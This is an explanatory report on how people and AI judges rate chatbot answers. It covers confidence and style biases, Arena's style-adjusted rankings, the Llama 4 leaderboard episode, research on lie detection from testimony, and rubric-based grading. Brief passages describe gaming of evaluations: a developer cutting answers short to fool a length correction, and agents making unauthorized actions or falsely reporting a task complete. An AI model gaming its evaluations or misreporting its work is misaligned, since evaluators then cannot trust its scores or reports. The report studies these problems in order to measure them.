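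The difference remained when the researchers showed no picture of a robot and described the machine only as a computer algorithm (57 compared with 48). It was smaller for a general-knowledge task, choosing which of two countries has more people (63 compared with 59). In another experiment, participants who could change their answers after receiving advice did so more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did.

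There was no significant overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at recognizing emotions. To test whether expectations matter, they had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The algorithms then became equally accurate, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 compared with 55).

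The effect probably matters less when raters compare two AI answers than when they compare an AI answer with a human one. If raters assume both models are somewhat more confident than a person would be, neither gains an advantage. But if raters recognize a model with a good reputation, they may read the same words as more confident.

The experiments don't show how people interpret confidence in written answers, because the participants saw only choices and response times. They also rated how confident the robot seemed, not how likely it was to be right. The gap between robot and person narrowed as participants watched more choices, so experienced raters may be less affected than new ones.

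### How the less accurate model can win

Raters who miss more errors in assertive answers can rank two models in the wrong order. This could happen if they caught 60 percent of the errors in a plain model's answers but only 45 percent of those in an assertive model's, even if they never marked a correct answer as wrong.

| | Plain model | Assertive model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 24% |
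| Share of errors that raters catch | 60% | 45% |
| Apparent error rate | 12% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 8% | 13.2% |

The assertive model makes more errors but appears to make fewer. It will appear more accurate whenever its true error rate is less than about 1.33 times the plain model's (0.60 ÷ 0.45). If the plain model is wrong 20 percent of the time, the assertive model could be wrong almost 27 percent of the time and still appear more accurate.

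These numbers are invented, but Hosking and colleagues found a larger reversal between their authoritative and uncertain answers. The order would still be wrong if the models were more accurate. If the true error rates fell to 2 and 2.4 percent, the apparent rates would be 1.2 and 1.08 percent.

Collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely, because it reduces random error while all the raters remain more lenient toward assertive answers. If raters check 100 answers from each model, chance can easily outweigh the small difference in apparent error rates, and the assertive model will look better only about 60 percent of the time. With 10,000 answers each, it will look better more than 99 percent of the time.

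Having several raters vote on each answer can make the reversal worse. Suppose each rater misses errors independently, and an answer counts as wrong only if most raters mark it wrong.

| Raters per answer | Apparent error rate, plain model | Apparent error rate, assertive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 15.1% | 8.8% |

A majority vote improves accuracy when each person is more likely than not to be right. Here, each person will probably catch an error in a plain answer but probably miss one in an assertive answer, so a larger panel catches more errors in plain answers and fewer in assertive ones.

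It could help to count an answer as wrong if any one of three independent raters objects to it. The raters would then catch about 94 percent of the plain model's errors and 83 percent of the assertive model's. The apparent error rates would be 18.7 percent for the plain model and 20.0 percent for the assertive one, which ranks them correctly. But this works only if the raters miss different errors. If the same believable but invented detail fools all three, the two extra raters don't help. Real raters also sometimes object to correct answers, and this rule would count every such answer as an error.

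### Which courtroom findings transfer best?

The table ranks the main findings about witnesses from most to least applicable to raters of AI answers. The order is a judgment based on how directly researchers have tested each finding with AI and how similar the two situations are.

| Finding about witnesses | How well it transfers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on manner when they can't easily check the facts | Very well | Experiments with AI answers have found the same thing |
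| Confidence is a good guide only under certain conditions | Well | Training and the type of task affect how informative a model's confidence is |
| The value of a verdict depends on how many statements are false | Well | The arithmetic is the same, but error rates must come from the model and task in question |
| People lose trust in a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong | Partly | People react this way to AI too, but raters rarely learn about errors |
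| Most cues to the truth are weak | Partly | A model's wording is usually a weak cue, but stated percentages can be much better |
| People detect lies with about 54 percent accuracy | Poorly | Most model errors are not lies, and raters can look things up |
| Eye contact is a poor sign of honesty | Not at all | Written answers have no face |

The weakness of cues is the part of the comparison most likely to change, because developers may learn to make a model's wording match its accuracy. Raters would then have good reason to trust assertive answers more than hedged ones. To check whether wording had become a good cue, evaluators would still need questions with known answers, and they would have to repeat the test after each new release.

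## Does hiding style, or adjusting scores for it, help?

Both remedies can make a ranking depend less on style, but neither gives raters new information about whether an answer is correct. Hiding a model's name has little downside and removes an obvious source of bias. Rewriting answers in a neutral style is riskier because the rewriter can change their claims. Adjusting scores afterward has moved some well-known models several places in the rankings, but it corrects only for features that someone has measured and can't reveal errors that no rater noticed.

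### Hiding the model's name

Morabito and colleagues found that a flattering description can raise people's opinion of a model before they use it, so a comparison site has good reason to keep its models anonymous. Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started and the company Arena now runs, hides the models' names during voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, users learn the names right after they vote, and only votes cast before then count toward the rankings.

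A rating is supposed to measure how good a model is, and it can't do that if raters start from the model's reputation. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer could still reasonably consider how well the model has done in the past, since a reputation can be accurate.

Anonymity is hard to maintain. Some users ask a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find attempts to identify a model and discards those votes, which make up less than 4 percent of the total according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This filter only covers such attempts, so it would miss a user who recognizes a model from its writing.

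Earlier turns in a conversation can also favor one model over another. Arena's users can keep going after a vote, and two new models then continue the conversation. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer. In May 2026, Arena reported that models had a similar advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Users may like a consistent manner, or a model may be better at continuing text that resembles its own.

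Even waiting time can act as a cue. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users of a chat application compare their current model with an anonymous one. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought. A site could hide this cue by showing the answers only once both are complete.

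Arena and Scale AI count votes, not correct judgments, so their results don't reveal whether anonymity makes raters more accurate.

### Removing formatting and matching length

Preferred answers tend to have more formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of preferred answers and 4.5 percent of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8 and 31.7 percent. Preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160. These differences alone don't prove that formatting wins votes, because better models may also format their answers more.

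Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on AI judges by removing a single feature from answers and asking the judges to compare the versions with and without it. With 200 pairs for each feature and ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the version with a list about 76 percent of the time. The content was identical, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the formatted version about 50 percent of the time. Showing the same pairs to people would reveal how much formatting alone affects human raters.

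The study also suggests that a developer who removes formatting from training data has to be thorough. After the researchers deleted every training example that contained bold text, a reward model still chose bold text 57.5 percent of the time, although this is only just more than chance would plausibly produce with 200 pairs. When they added comparisons that favored bold text, equal to 0.7 percent of the original data, the figure rose to 88 percent.

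Formatting can also be useful. Numbered steps help someone follow instructions, and a table may be the clearest way to compare four products. An evaluator who turns everything into plain paragraphs will penalize a model that organized its answer well. Applying the same formatting rules to both answers would preserve more of the benefit of formatting. It would also help models that don't consistently produce formatted text. Scale AI showed such models' answers as they were, and these models tended to rank lower.

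Evaluators can match length in several ways, each with a drawback. They can give both models a word limit, but then they test answers that ordinary users wouldn't receive. They can cut the longer answer, but this may remove a caveat at the end. Or they can use only pairs that happen to be similar in length, which leaves the answers intact but discards votes and may overrepresent simple questions.

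In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, answer length affected people's confidence but not their ability to spot wrong answers. Matching length may therefore reduce misplaced confidence without helping raters find errors, though it would at least stop them from preferring a wrong answer because it is padded.

### Rewriting both answers in a neutral style

A more ambitious approach is to have an editor or another AI model rewrite both answers in the same plain tone. Rewriting only one could give the other an advantage just because it sounds livelier.

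Experiments on testimony give little reason to expect that hiding style would make judgments much more accurate. People judged transcripts about as accurately as video with sound, and the studies of veiled witnesses conflict. But hiding style may help raters of AI answers more, because Hosking and colleagues' raters missed far more factual errors in authoritative answers than in uncertain ones. If tone caused even part of that difference, neutral wording could help raters notice many more errors. To test this directly, researchers could give raters the same answers, with known errors, in their original and neutral wording.

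The main danger is that the rewriter changes the claims. Suppose a model writes, "The lease probably lets you sublet, but I can't be sure without seeing clause 12." A careless rewriter might turn this into "The lease allows subletting." The rater will then blame the model for a claim it never made if clause 12 forbids subletting, or credit it with more certainty than it expressed if subletting is allowed.

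Hedges are especially hard to standardize because a word like "probably" changes both how assertive a sentence sounds and what it means. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones in *Wrong with Confidence*, so deleting hedges would remove a sometimes useful sign that an answer may be wrong. But if every hedge stays, raters can still penalize doubt. Length and formatting are easier to standardize because an editor can often change them without changing the claim.

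A rewriter may also correct mistakes. If the rewriter is an AI model that knows the right date of a treaty, it might silently replace a wrong one, and the rater would then be judging the rewriter's knowledge. Even rare changes matter when the models being compared are accurate. If two models are wrong in 2 and 2.4 percent of their answers, a rewriter that alters a claim in 1 percent of answers makes a change larger than the 0.4-point gap between them. Changes that affect both models equally would mostly add noise, but correcting one model's errors more often than the other's could reverse the ranking.

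In the experiments by Hosking, Steyvers and their colleagues, changing the tone also changed some of the substance, but the models were writing new text. A rewriter that puts a finished answer into a neutral style may change less, but evaluators should still compare the claims and hedges in both versions before showing raters the neutral one.

### How style adjustment works

Style adjustment leaves the answers alone and changes the calculation that turns votes into scores. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula, with a "strength" for each AI model in place of a rating. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added terms for style:

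P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*))

*D* = strength of A − strength of B + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings. Each *w* is a weight that measures how strongly votes follow that feature. LMSYS finds the model strengths and weights that best predict the votes, then sets every *z* to zero and ranks the models by strength alone. This estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

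For length, LMSYS starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes the result so that it can compare the weights of different features. It doesn't explain exactly how, but the usual method would make one unit equal to one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference in length.

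The calculation can separate length from strength because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two models, A and B, each win half the time when their answers are equally long, but A wins 56 percent of the time when its answer is one unit longer. The best fit gives the models equal strength and a weight of about 0.24 to length. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer, the votes between A and B could not show whether A won because its answers were better or because they were longer.

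### What Arena found in 2024 and 2025

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table gives the weights from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
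| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest weight. With two equally strong models and no other difference in style, an answer that is one unit longer has a 56 percent chance of winning:

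1 / (1 + e^(−0.238)) = 0.56

That advantage equals about 41 Elo points. An answer two units longer would win about 62 percent of the time. One more unit of headings raises the chance of winning only to about 51 percent.

Formatting looks more important when the calculation leaves out length. In the 2024 analysis, the weight for lists was 0.111 without length and 0.031 with it. Long answers often contain more lists, so without length in the calculation, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length.

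The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking considerably. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up as far apart as 4th and 18th. LMSYS says the original ranking put Claude lower than anecdotal experience suggested, but a better match with anecdotes is weak evidence that the new order is right. Comparing both rankings with results on questions that have known answers would be a stronger test.

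When Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone and emojis as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. These raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone alone because they don't adjust for differences between the models in strength or answer length. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and like it when it does.

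Scale AI's leaderboard shows a similar preference for length. The answer on the left won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved the wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on Chatbot Arena, but the site had tested an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, which showed that it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

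The experimental version ranked second without style adjustment and fifth with it. The released version later ranked 32nd, so adjusting for length and formatting accounted for only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from features the adjustment left out, such as friendliness, or from real differences in answer quality. Emojis were probably not the main reason for the high score, because their weight in Chen and colleagues' analysis is close to zero.

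Rank is a rough measure here. The Decoder points out that many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change could move a model far down the list. Even so, anyone who relied on the adjusted ranking would have expected far more from the released model than it delivered.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a developer whose model enters the leaderboard shortly before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the new version.

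Developers may still test several anonymous versions and choose which one to release. Critics have argued that this inflates scores, because the version that gets lucky votes looks best. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. But if a developer picks the version whose manner people like most, new votes won't remove that advantage, because people will still like its manner after release.

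### When length carries real content

Style adjustment assumes that a longer answer's extra length helps it win without adding anything of value. That is true of padding, but not of a second example that makes an explanation clear or a warning that the shorter answer left out. LMSYS acknowledges that its data are observational and that length may correlate with quality. For instance, a reasoning question may need a long answer because the model has to work through the steps.

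If half of the weight on length reflects useful content, the adjustment over-penalizes models that write longer answers. A model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' loses about 41 points when it should lose only 21. Nobody can determine from votes alone how much of the weight reflects useful content. LMSYS planned randomized trials, which could vary length or formatting while keeping the content as similar as possible.

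Loading time is a clearer example. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model works on a problem for longer before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but were slower. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking from second place to seventh. Some users may have been impressed by the wait itself, but the adjustment probably also removed some credit for better answers that took time to produce.

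An earlier correction for AI judges has the same problem. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test in 2024, had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) predicted the judge's choices from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero, much as LMSYS later did for human votes.

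The researchers tested whether developers could still raise their scores with longer answers by telling models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was told to be detailed. After the correction for length, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The concise answers still did worse, either because the correction was incomplete or because those answers left out something useful.

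The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain the improvement (*p* = 0.07). Human voters on Arena also favor long answers, so a closer match with their ranking suggests that the AI judge had been more biased toward length than people were. The closer match doesn't prove that the corrected scores were free of length bias.

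Dubois and colleagues also found that a developer could cheat the correction by cutting answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The losses would then coincide with short answers, and the correction would treat them as an effect of length instead of the model's quality. The researchers reduced this risk by limiting how much weight the calculation could give to length.

### One weight for many raters

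A style weight is an average over all voters. Some people want a two-line answer and others want every step, so the adjusted ranking may suit neither group. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. Their average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model.

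Much of this disagreement may be noise. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts, which would give each of 20 models only about six comparisons per person. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes could easily produce different rankings. The study justifies measuring how style preferences vary between raters, but it can't show how much they vary.

### Errors that no rater noticed

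Adjustment can correct only for the features in the formula. In the earlier example, an assertive model appeared more accurate than a plain one because raters caught a smaller share of its errors. If the two models' answers have the same length and formatting, every *z* is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing and the less accurate model still looks better.

Chen and colleagues' tone scale would not solve this, because it measures how positive an answer sounds, not how certain. A neutral sentence can be completely assertive. Evaluators could add a measure of assertiveness to the formula, which would lower the scores of models that benefit from sounding sure. But the formula would deduct as much for a confident right answer as for an equally confident wrong one. If raters couldn't tell the two apart, a statistician can't do so later from their votes.

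Evaluators have to check some answers independently, as Hosking and colleagues did, to estimate how many errors raters missed. If raters caught 45 percent of the assertive model's errors in the checked answers, evaluators can divide its apparent error rate of 10.8 percent by 0.45 to get the true rate of 24 percent. The same calculation for the plain model (12 ÷ 0.60) gives 20 percent, which correctly ranks the plain model as more accurate. This works only if the checked answers are typical of the rest and raters rarely mark correct answers as wrong.

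### Arena's practice in 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style adjustment, so readers can compare them to see which models' ranks depend most on length and formatting. It has also released the code that calculates the rankings, along with 140,000 votes, so outsiders can try adjusting for other features.

In August 2025, the company made the unadjusted version the default for search, where it had found that style affects votes differently than in ordinary chat. It has also used the method to correct for biases unrelated to style. Since May 2026, the formula has adjusted for the advantage a model has when the earlier turns came from a model by the same developer, and for a tendency to favor the answer on the left in comparisons that began as ordinary chats.

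Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on overall preference. One for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, tracks signals such as how often users express disapproval or have to correct the agent. In October 2026, Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses past human votes to give a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. A reward model trained on millions of those votes judges the new model's answers, and Arena calculates the score in the usual way. In a test on models released after April 2026, the resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the one based on live votes, which is good evidence that the reward model can predict which models people will prefer. Any preference for length or confidence that voters share would help it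 do so. A kind of error that past voters overlooked could also now raise a new model's score before anyone has read its answers.

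## Do narrower questions and rubrics help?

Narrower questions can make judgments more accurate if people can answer them and they concern something that differs between true and false statements. Splitting a score into parts does little to help a rater who doesn't check facts. Rubrics often make raters agree more, but few studies have tested whether they also help raters catch more errors.

### Judging only how detailed a statement is

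People may detect lies better if they judge a single useful cue instead of trying to spot lies directly. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies that tested this, mostly using the amount of detail in a statement as the cue.

In the first three studies, participants read students' accounts of what they had been doing on campus. Half the accounts were true, and the other half came from students who were hiding that they had just acted out the theft of an exam. Some participants rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or how easily someone could verify it, for example from a card payment or a witness.

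In the second and third studies, which together had 338 participants, truthfulness ratings averaged 27 for true accounts and 25 for false ones on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings of detail averaged 37 for true accounts and 15 for false ones. The researchers then averaged the ratings of each account and used a cut-off to classify it as true or false. They classified 50 to 52 percent of the accounts correctly using free judgments, 65 to 67 percent using ratings of detail, and 69 to 70 percent using ratings of verifiability.

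These percentages come from pooled ratings, so they aren't directly comparable with the usual 54 percent for individual judges. The researchers took the cut-off from one study and tested it on the other, but both used the same 64 accounts, so only the judges were new. A fourth study with German interview transcripts gave a similar result.

In the sixth study, four interviewers rated the detail in people's answers from 0 to 10 while questioning 44 people, and judged anyone who scored 6 or more to be truthful. They correctly classified 91 percent of the truth-tellers and 67 percent of the liars, but the study had no comparison group of interviewers who judged freely. The choice of cue mattered, since when participants in another study rated how much speakers looked away, the ratings barely differed between liars and truth-tellers.

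The last two studies tested whether one cue works better than several. Some participants judged only how detailed a statement was before deciding whether it was true. Others also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated both comparisons with 549 new participants.

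| Instructions for judging detail | Study | Detail only | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit decision rule | Original Study 8 | 58.9% | 54.3% |
| No explicit decision rule | 2025 replication | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Explicit decision rule | Original Study 9 | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Explicit decision rule | 2025 replication | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The replication confirmed the result of Study 9 but not that of Study 8. Even the confirmed advantage shrank from about seven points to three, and the new data were only 1.2 times as likely if the methods differed as if they didn't. It is therefore doubtful that using one cue is much better than using four. A clear rule for turning the rating into a verdict may matter more, since people who judged only detail did better when they had such a rule.

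The advantage over free judgment has more support. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) found that 109 people were right 60.9 percent of the time when they followed a rule about detail and 52.6 percent when they judged freely. Reading the statements instead of watching them on video made no clear difference.

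Lob and colleagues then chose videos in which eye contact was misleading. The truth-tellers looked away 80 percent of the time and the liars only 29 percent. In a study of 88 students, the detail rule was 83.5 percent accurate on ordinary videos, compared with 57.1 percent for free judgment. On the misleading videos its advantage almost disappeared, at 59.5 percent compared with 56.8 percent. But when 143 other students judged the same videos, the rule was still far more accurate on the misleading ones, at 68.0 percent compared with 39.4 percent.

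In both studies, students who used the rule still did worse on the misleading videos than on the ordinary ones. Eye contact may not be the only reason, because detail was also a weaker cue in the misleading videos. Interviewers had originally rated the true accounts in the ordinary videos an average of 7 out of 10 for detail and the false ones 3. In the misleading videos, the averages were 6.5 and 4.5.

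### Why detail is a poor cue in AI answers

Detail is a useful sign of honesty because it is harder for liars to provide. Someone who really waited at a bus stop can describe it from memory, while a liar has to invent the description, and each invented detail could expose the lie. An AI model has no personal memory of the events it describes, and it can produce a date, a statistic or a quotation just as easily when it is wrong as when it is right.

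Verschuere and colleagues tested the rule only on accounts of past events by people who could give details, and they suggest that other cues may work better for problems such as fake news. Detail also tends to make an account longer. In Lob's ordinary videos, the true accounts averaged 694 words and the false ones 262. A rater who applied the rule to AI answers could end up mostly rewarding length.

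The method may still be useful with a different cue. For contract summaries, for example, raters could judge only whether each deadline appears in the contract, and reject any summary with a wrong one. Evaluators would first have to show that the cue predicts correctness on answers they have already checked.

### An early rubric for testimony

Psychologists used something like a rubric to assess testimony decades before anyone applied one to AI answers. In criteria-based content analysis, which Steller and Köhnken set out in 1989, a trained analyst checks the transcript of an interview with a witness, often a child in a sexual abuse case, against 19 criteria. These include a logical structure, plenty of detail, reported conversations and unexpected complications. Analysts treat each as a sign that the account comes from experience. Spontaneous corrections also count in the witness's favor,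 although most people think liars correct themselves more.

The analysis is one part of a longer procedure, Statement Validity Analysis, which also considers whether something else, such as leading questions, could explain the result. Verschuere and colleagues put its accuracy at roughly 59 to 79 percent, the same range as their own results. The procedure requires trained analysts and a lot of time. It has no fixed score above which a statement counts as true, so two analysts could mark the same criteria and reach different verdicts.

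A longer list of cues can make the final verdict harder. One training program, the Aberdeen Report Judgement Scales, takes three weeks because it covers 52 cues. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated statements on 11 cues before deciding whether each was true. They correctly rated the true statements as more detailed but failed to use this information in their verdicts, which were no better than chance. Someone who scores AI answers with a rubric can avoid this problem by calculating the total from the marks instead of asking the rater for a separate overall opinion.

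### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

After finding that judges favored long answers with errors, Wu and Aji had them compare the same answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table shows Elo ratings for two of the 12 kinds of answer.

| Judge and question | Short, correct answer | Long answer with several minor factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, overall | 970 | 1032 |
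| Crowd workers, accuracy | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts, overall | 1029 | 1024 |
| Experts, accuracy | 1040 | 1044 |
| GPT-4, overall | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 1158 | 993 |

GPT-4 preferred the long answer overall but correctly rated the short one more accurate. The crowd workers' ratings hardly changed, and on accuracy they rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). The experts' ratings also changed little, and Wu and Aji suggest that experts already prioritized accuracy in their overall choices.

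GPT-4 often detected errors but gave too much weight to other qualities, so a separate question about accuracy helped. Crowd workers generally didn't check the facts, and a separate question couldn't give them the information they lacked. They could only judge accuracy by how the answer looked, which was also the basis of their overall score.

A simple calculation shows how much checking is needed. Suppose a rater checks a share *c* of answers and judges the rest by polish. When the rater checks, the correct answer gets *a* more points for accuracy than the wrong one. Otherwise, the more polished wrong answer gets *s* more points. On average,

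lead of the correct answer = *c* × *a* − (1 − *c*) × *s*

If *a* is 2, *s* is 1 and the rater checks 20 percent of the time, the correct answer scores 0.4 points lower on average on a scale meant to measure accuracy. It scores higher only if the rater checks more than a third of the time.

The layout of the task may also have helped GPT-4, which answered the three questions in separate queries. People answered all three on one screen, which makes it easier for a general impression to affect every score, much as Hosking's raters reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

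### Marking individual claims

Whether a whole answer contains a factual error is still a broad question. A rater has to check every claim to justify answering "no", which may be partly why Hosking's raters missed so many errors.

Translation researchers often use a narrower framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which inspired Wu and Aji's separate scales. A reviewer marks the words that contain an error and records its type and severity, and evaluators then calculate a score from these marks. A second reviewer can check whether a marked phrase is really wrong, which is impossible with only a score of 4 out of 5.

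In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to long AI-written reports on computer science questions. Five experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the topic, and picked five to eight central claims to compare with the cited sources. They also ranked reports in sets of three by overall preference, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set.

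The experts' overall preferences often differed from their own marks on the separate criteria. They agreed with one another on only 55 percent of these preferences, with ties allowed. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to comparing whole systems, and that evaluators who want to measure one quality, such as the use of sources, need to ask about it directly.

A reviewer who checks only a few claims can easily miss an error. If a report makes 40 claims, two of them false, a reviewer who checks eight at random has a 36 percent chance of checking a false one. Checking the central claims makes sense because mistakes there do the most harm, but it leaves the minor claims unchecked. A claim can also match its cited source and still be false, because the source may be wrong.

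### Rubrics written by experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises urgent care but recommends the unsafe dose scores (7 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.1. A caring tone earns no points unless the rubric includes it. The grader still has to recognize that the dose is unsafe, but the criterion draws attention to the dose.

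Physicians write the criteria, but an AI model, GPT-4.1, usually does the grading. OpenAI compared the model's marks with 60,896 marks from physicians and reported a score of 0.709 on an index called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to getting "met" and "not met" right. A perfect match would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if both marks were equally common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample and got 0.707. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven subject areas, so the modest score partly reflects disagreement among physicians.

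A rubric can't list every mistake a model might make. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30 percent of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid. An answer could meet every positive criterion and avoid all of that content, but still contain a false claim that no criterion mentions. Marking individual claims would be a better way to find that error, but it wouldn't reveal an important warning the answer left out, so evaluators could reasonably use both methods.

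### Higher agreement is not higher accuracy

Specific questions usually make raters more consistent. In *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), 15 experienced annotators chose between AI answers to 20 questions in one of three ways. One group only picked the better answer. A second group first assessed each answer against a general five-point specification. The third first answered four to eight specific questions, which four annotators had written to check that an answer was accurate and supported by the source documents.

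| Method | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 71% | 0.04 |
| General specification | 80% | 0.32 |
| Specific questions | 86% | 0.52 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, so the first group's 71 percent agreement was barely better than chance. Annotators in the last group chose the answer that passed more of the tests 89 percent of the time, so the questions seem to have guided their choices. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not measure how often the chosen answer was correct. If the shared questions left out an important error, the whole group could easily overlook it.

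A rater can be consistent and wrong. Suppose the longer answer is right in 60 percent of pairs. Two raters who always choose the longer one will agree 100 percent of the time and be right 60 percent of the time. Two careful raters who are each right 85 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will agree on only about 75 percent of pairs:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

Someone who chose between these methods by agreement alone would pick the worse one.

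Agreement also depends on the subject. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed on 94.5 percent of 200 rubric decisions, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts comparing long reports agreed on 71.4 percent of overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.43. The gap doesn't measure how much rubrics help, because exam answers are easier to mark than research reports. Within the second study, kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law.

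Rubrics do not remove disagreement among specialists either. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 82,500 rubric decisions by one group of physicians with another group's decisions on the same items, and found substantial but uneven agreement. Experts can also agree fairly well without a rubric. In *ResearchQA* (2025), they agreed on 84 percent of their overall preferences between answers to research questions.

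### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In the most direct recent comparison, overall preference did better than rubrics, but length explains much of its advantage. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by varying how deep, precise, complete and nuanced the instructions asked the work to be. Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then either compared the answers in pairs or scored them with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task.

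In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Rubrics also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per answer versus 1.9 minutes per pair. On individual criteria, answers from different quality levels received the same mark about three-quarters of the time, so many criteria did not separate good work from excellent work.

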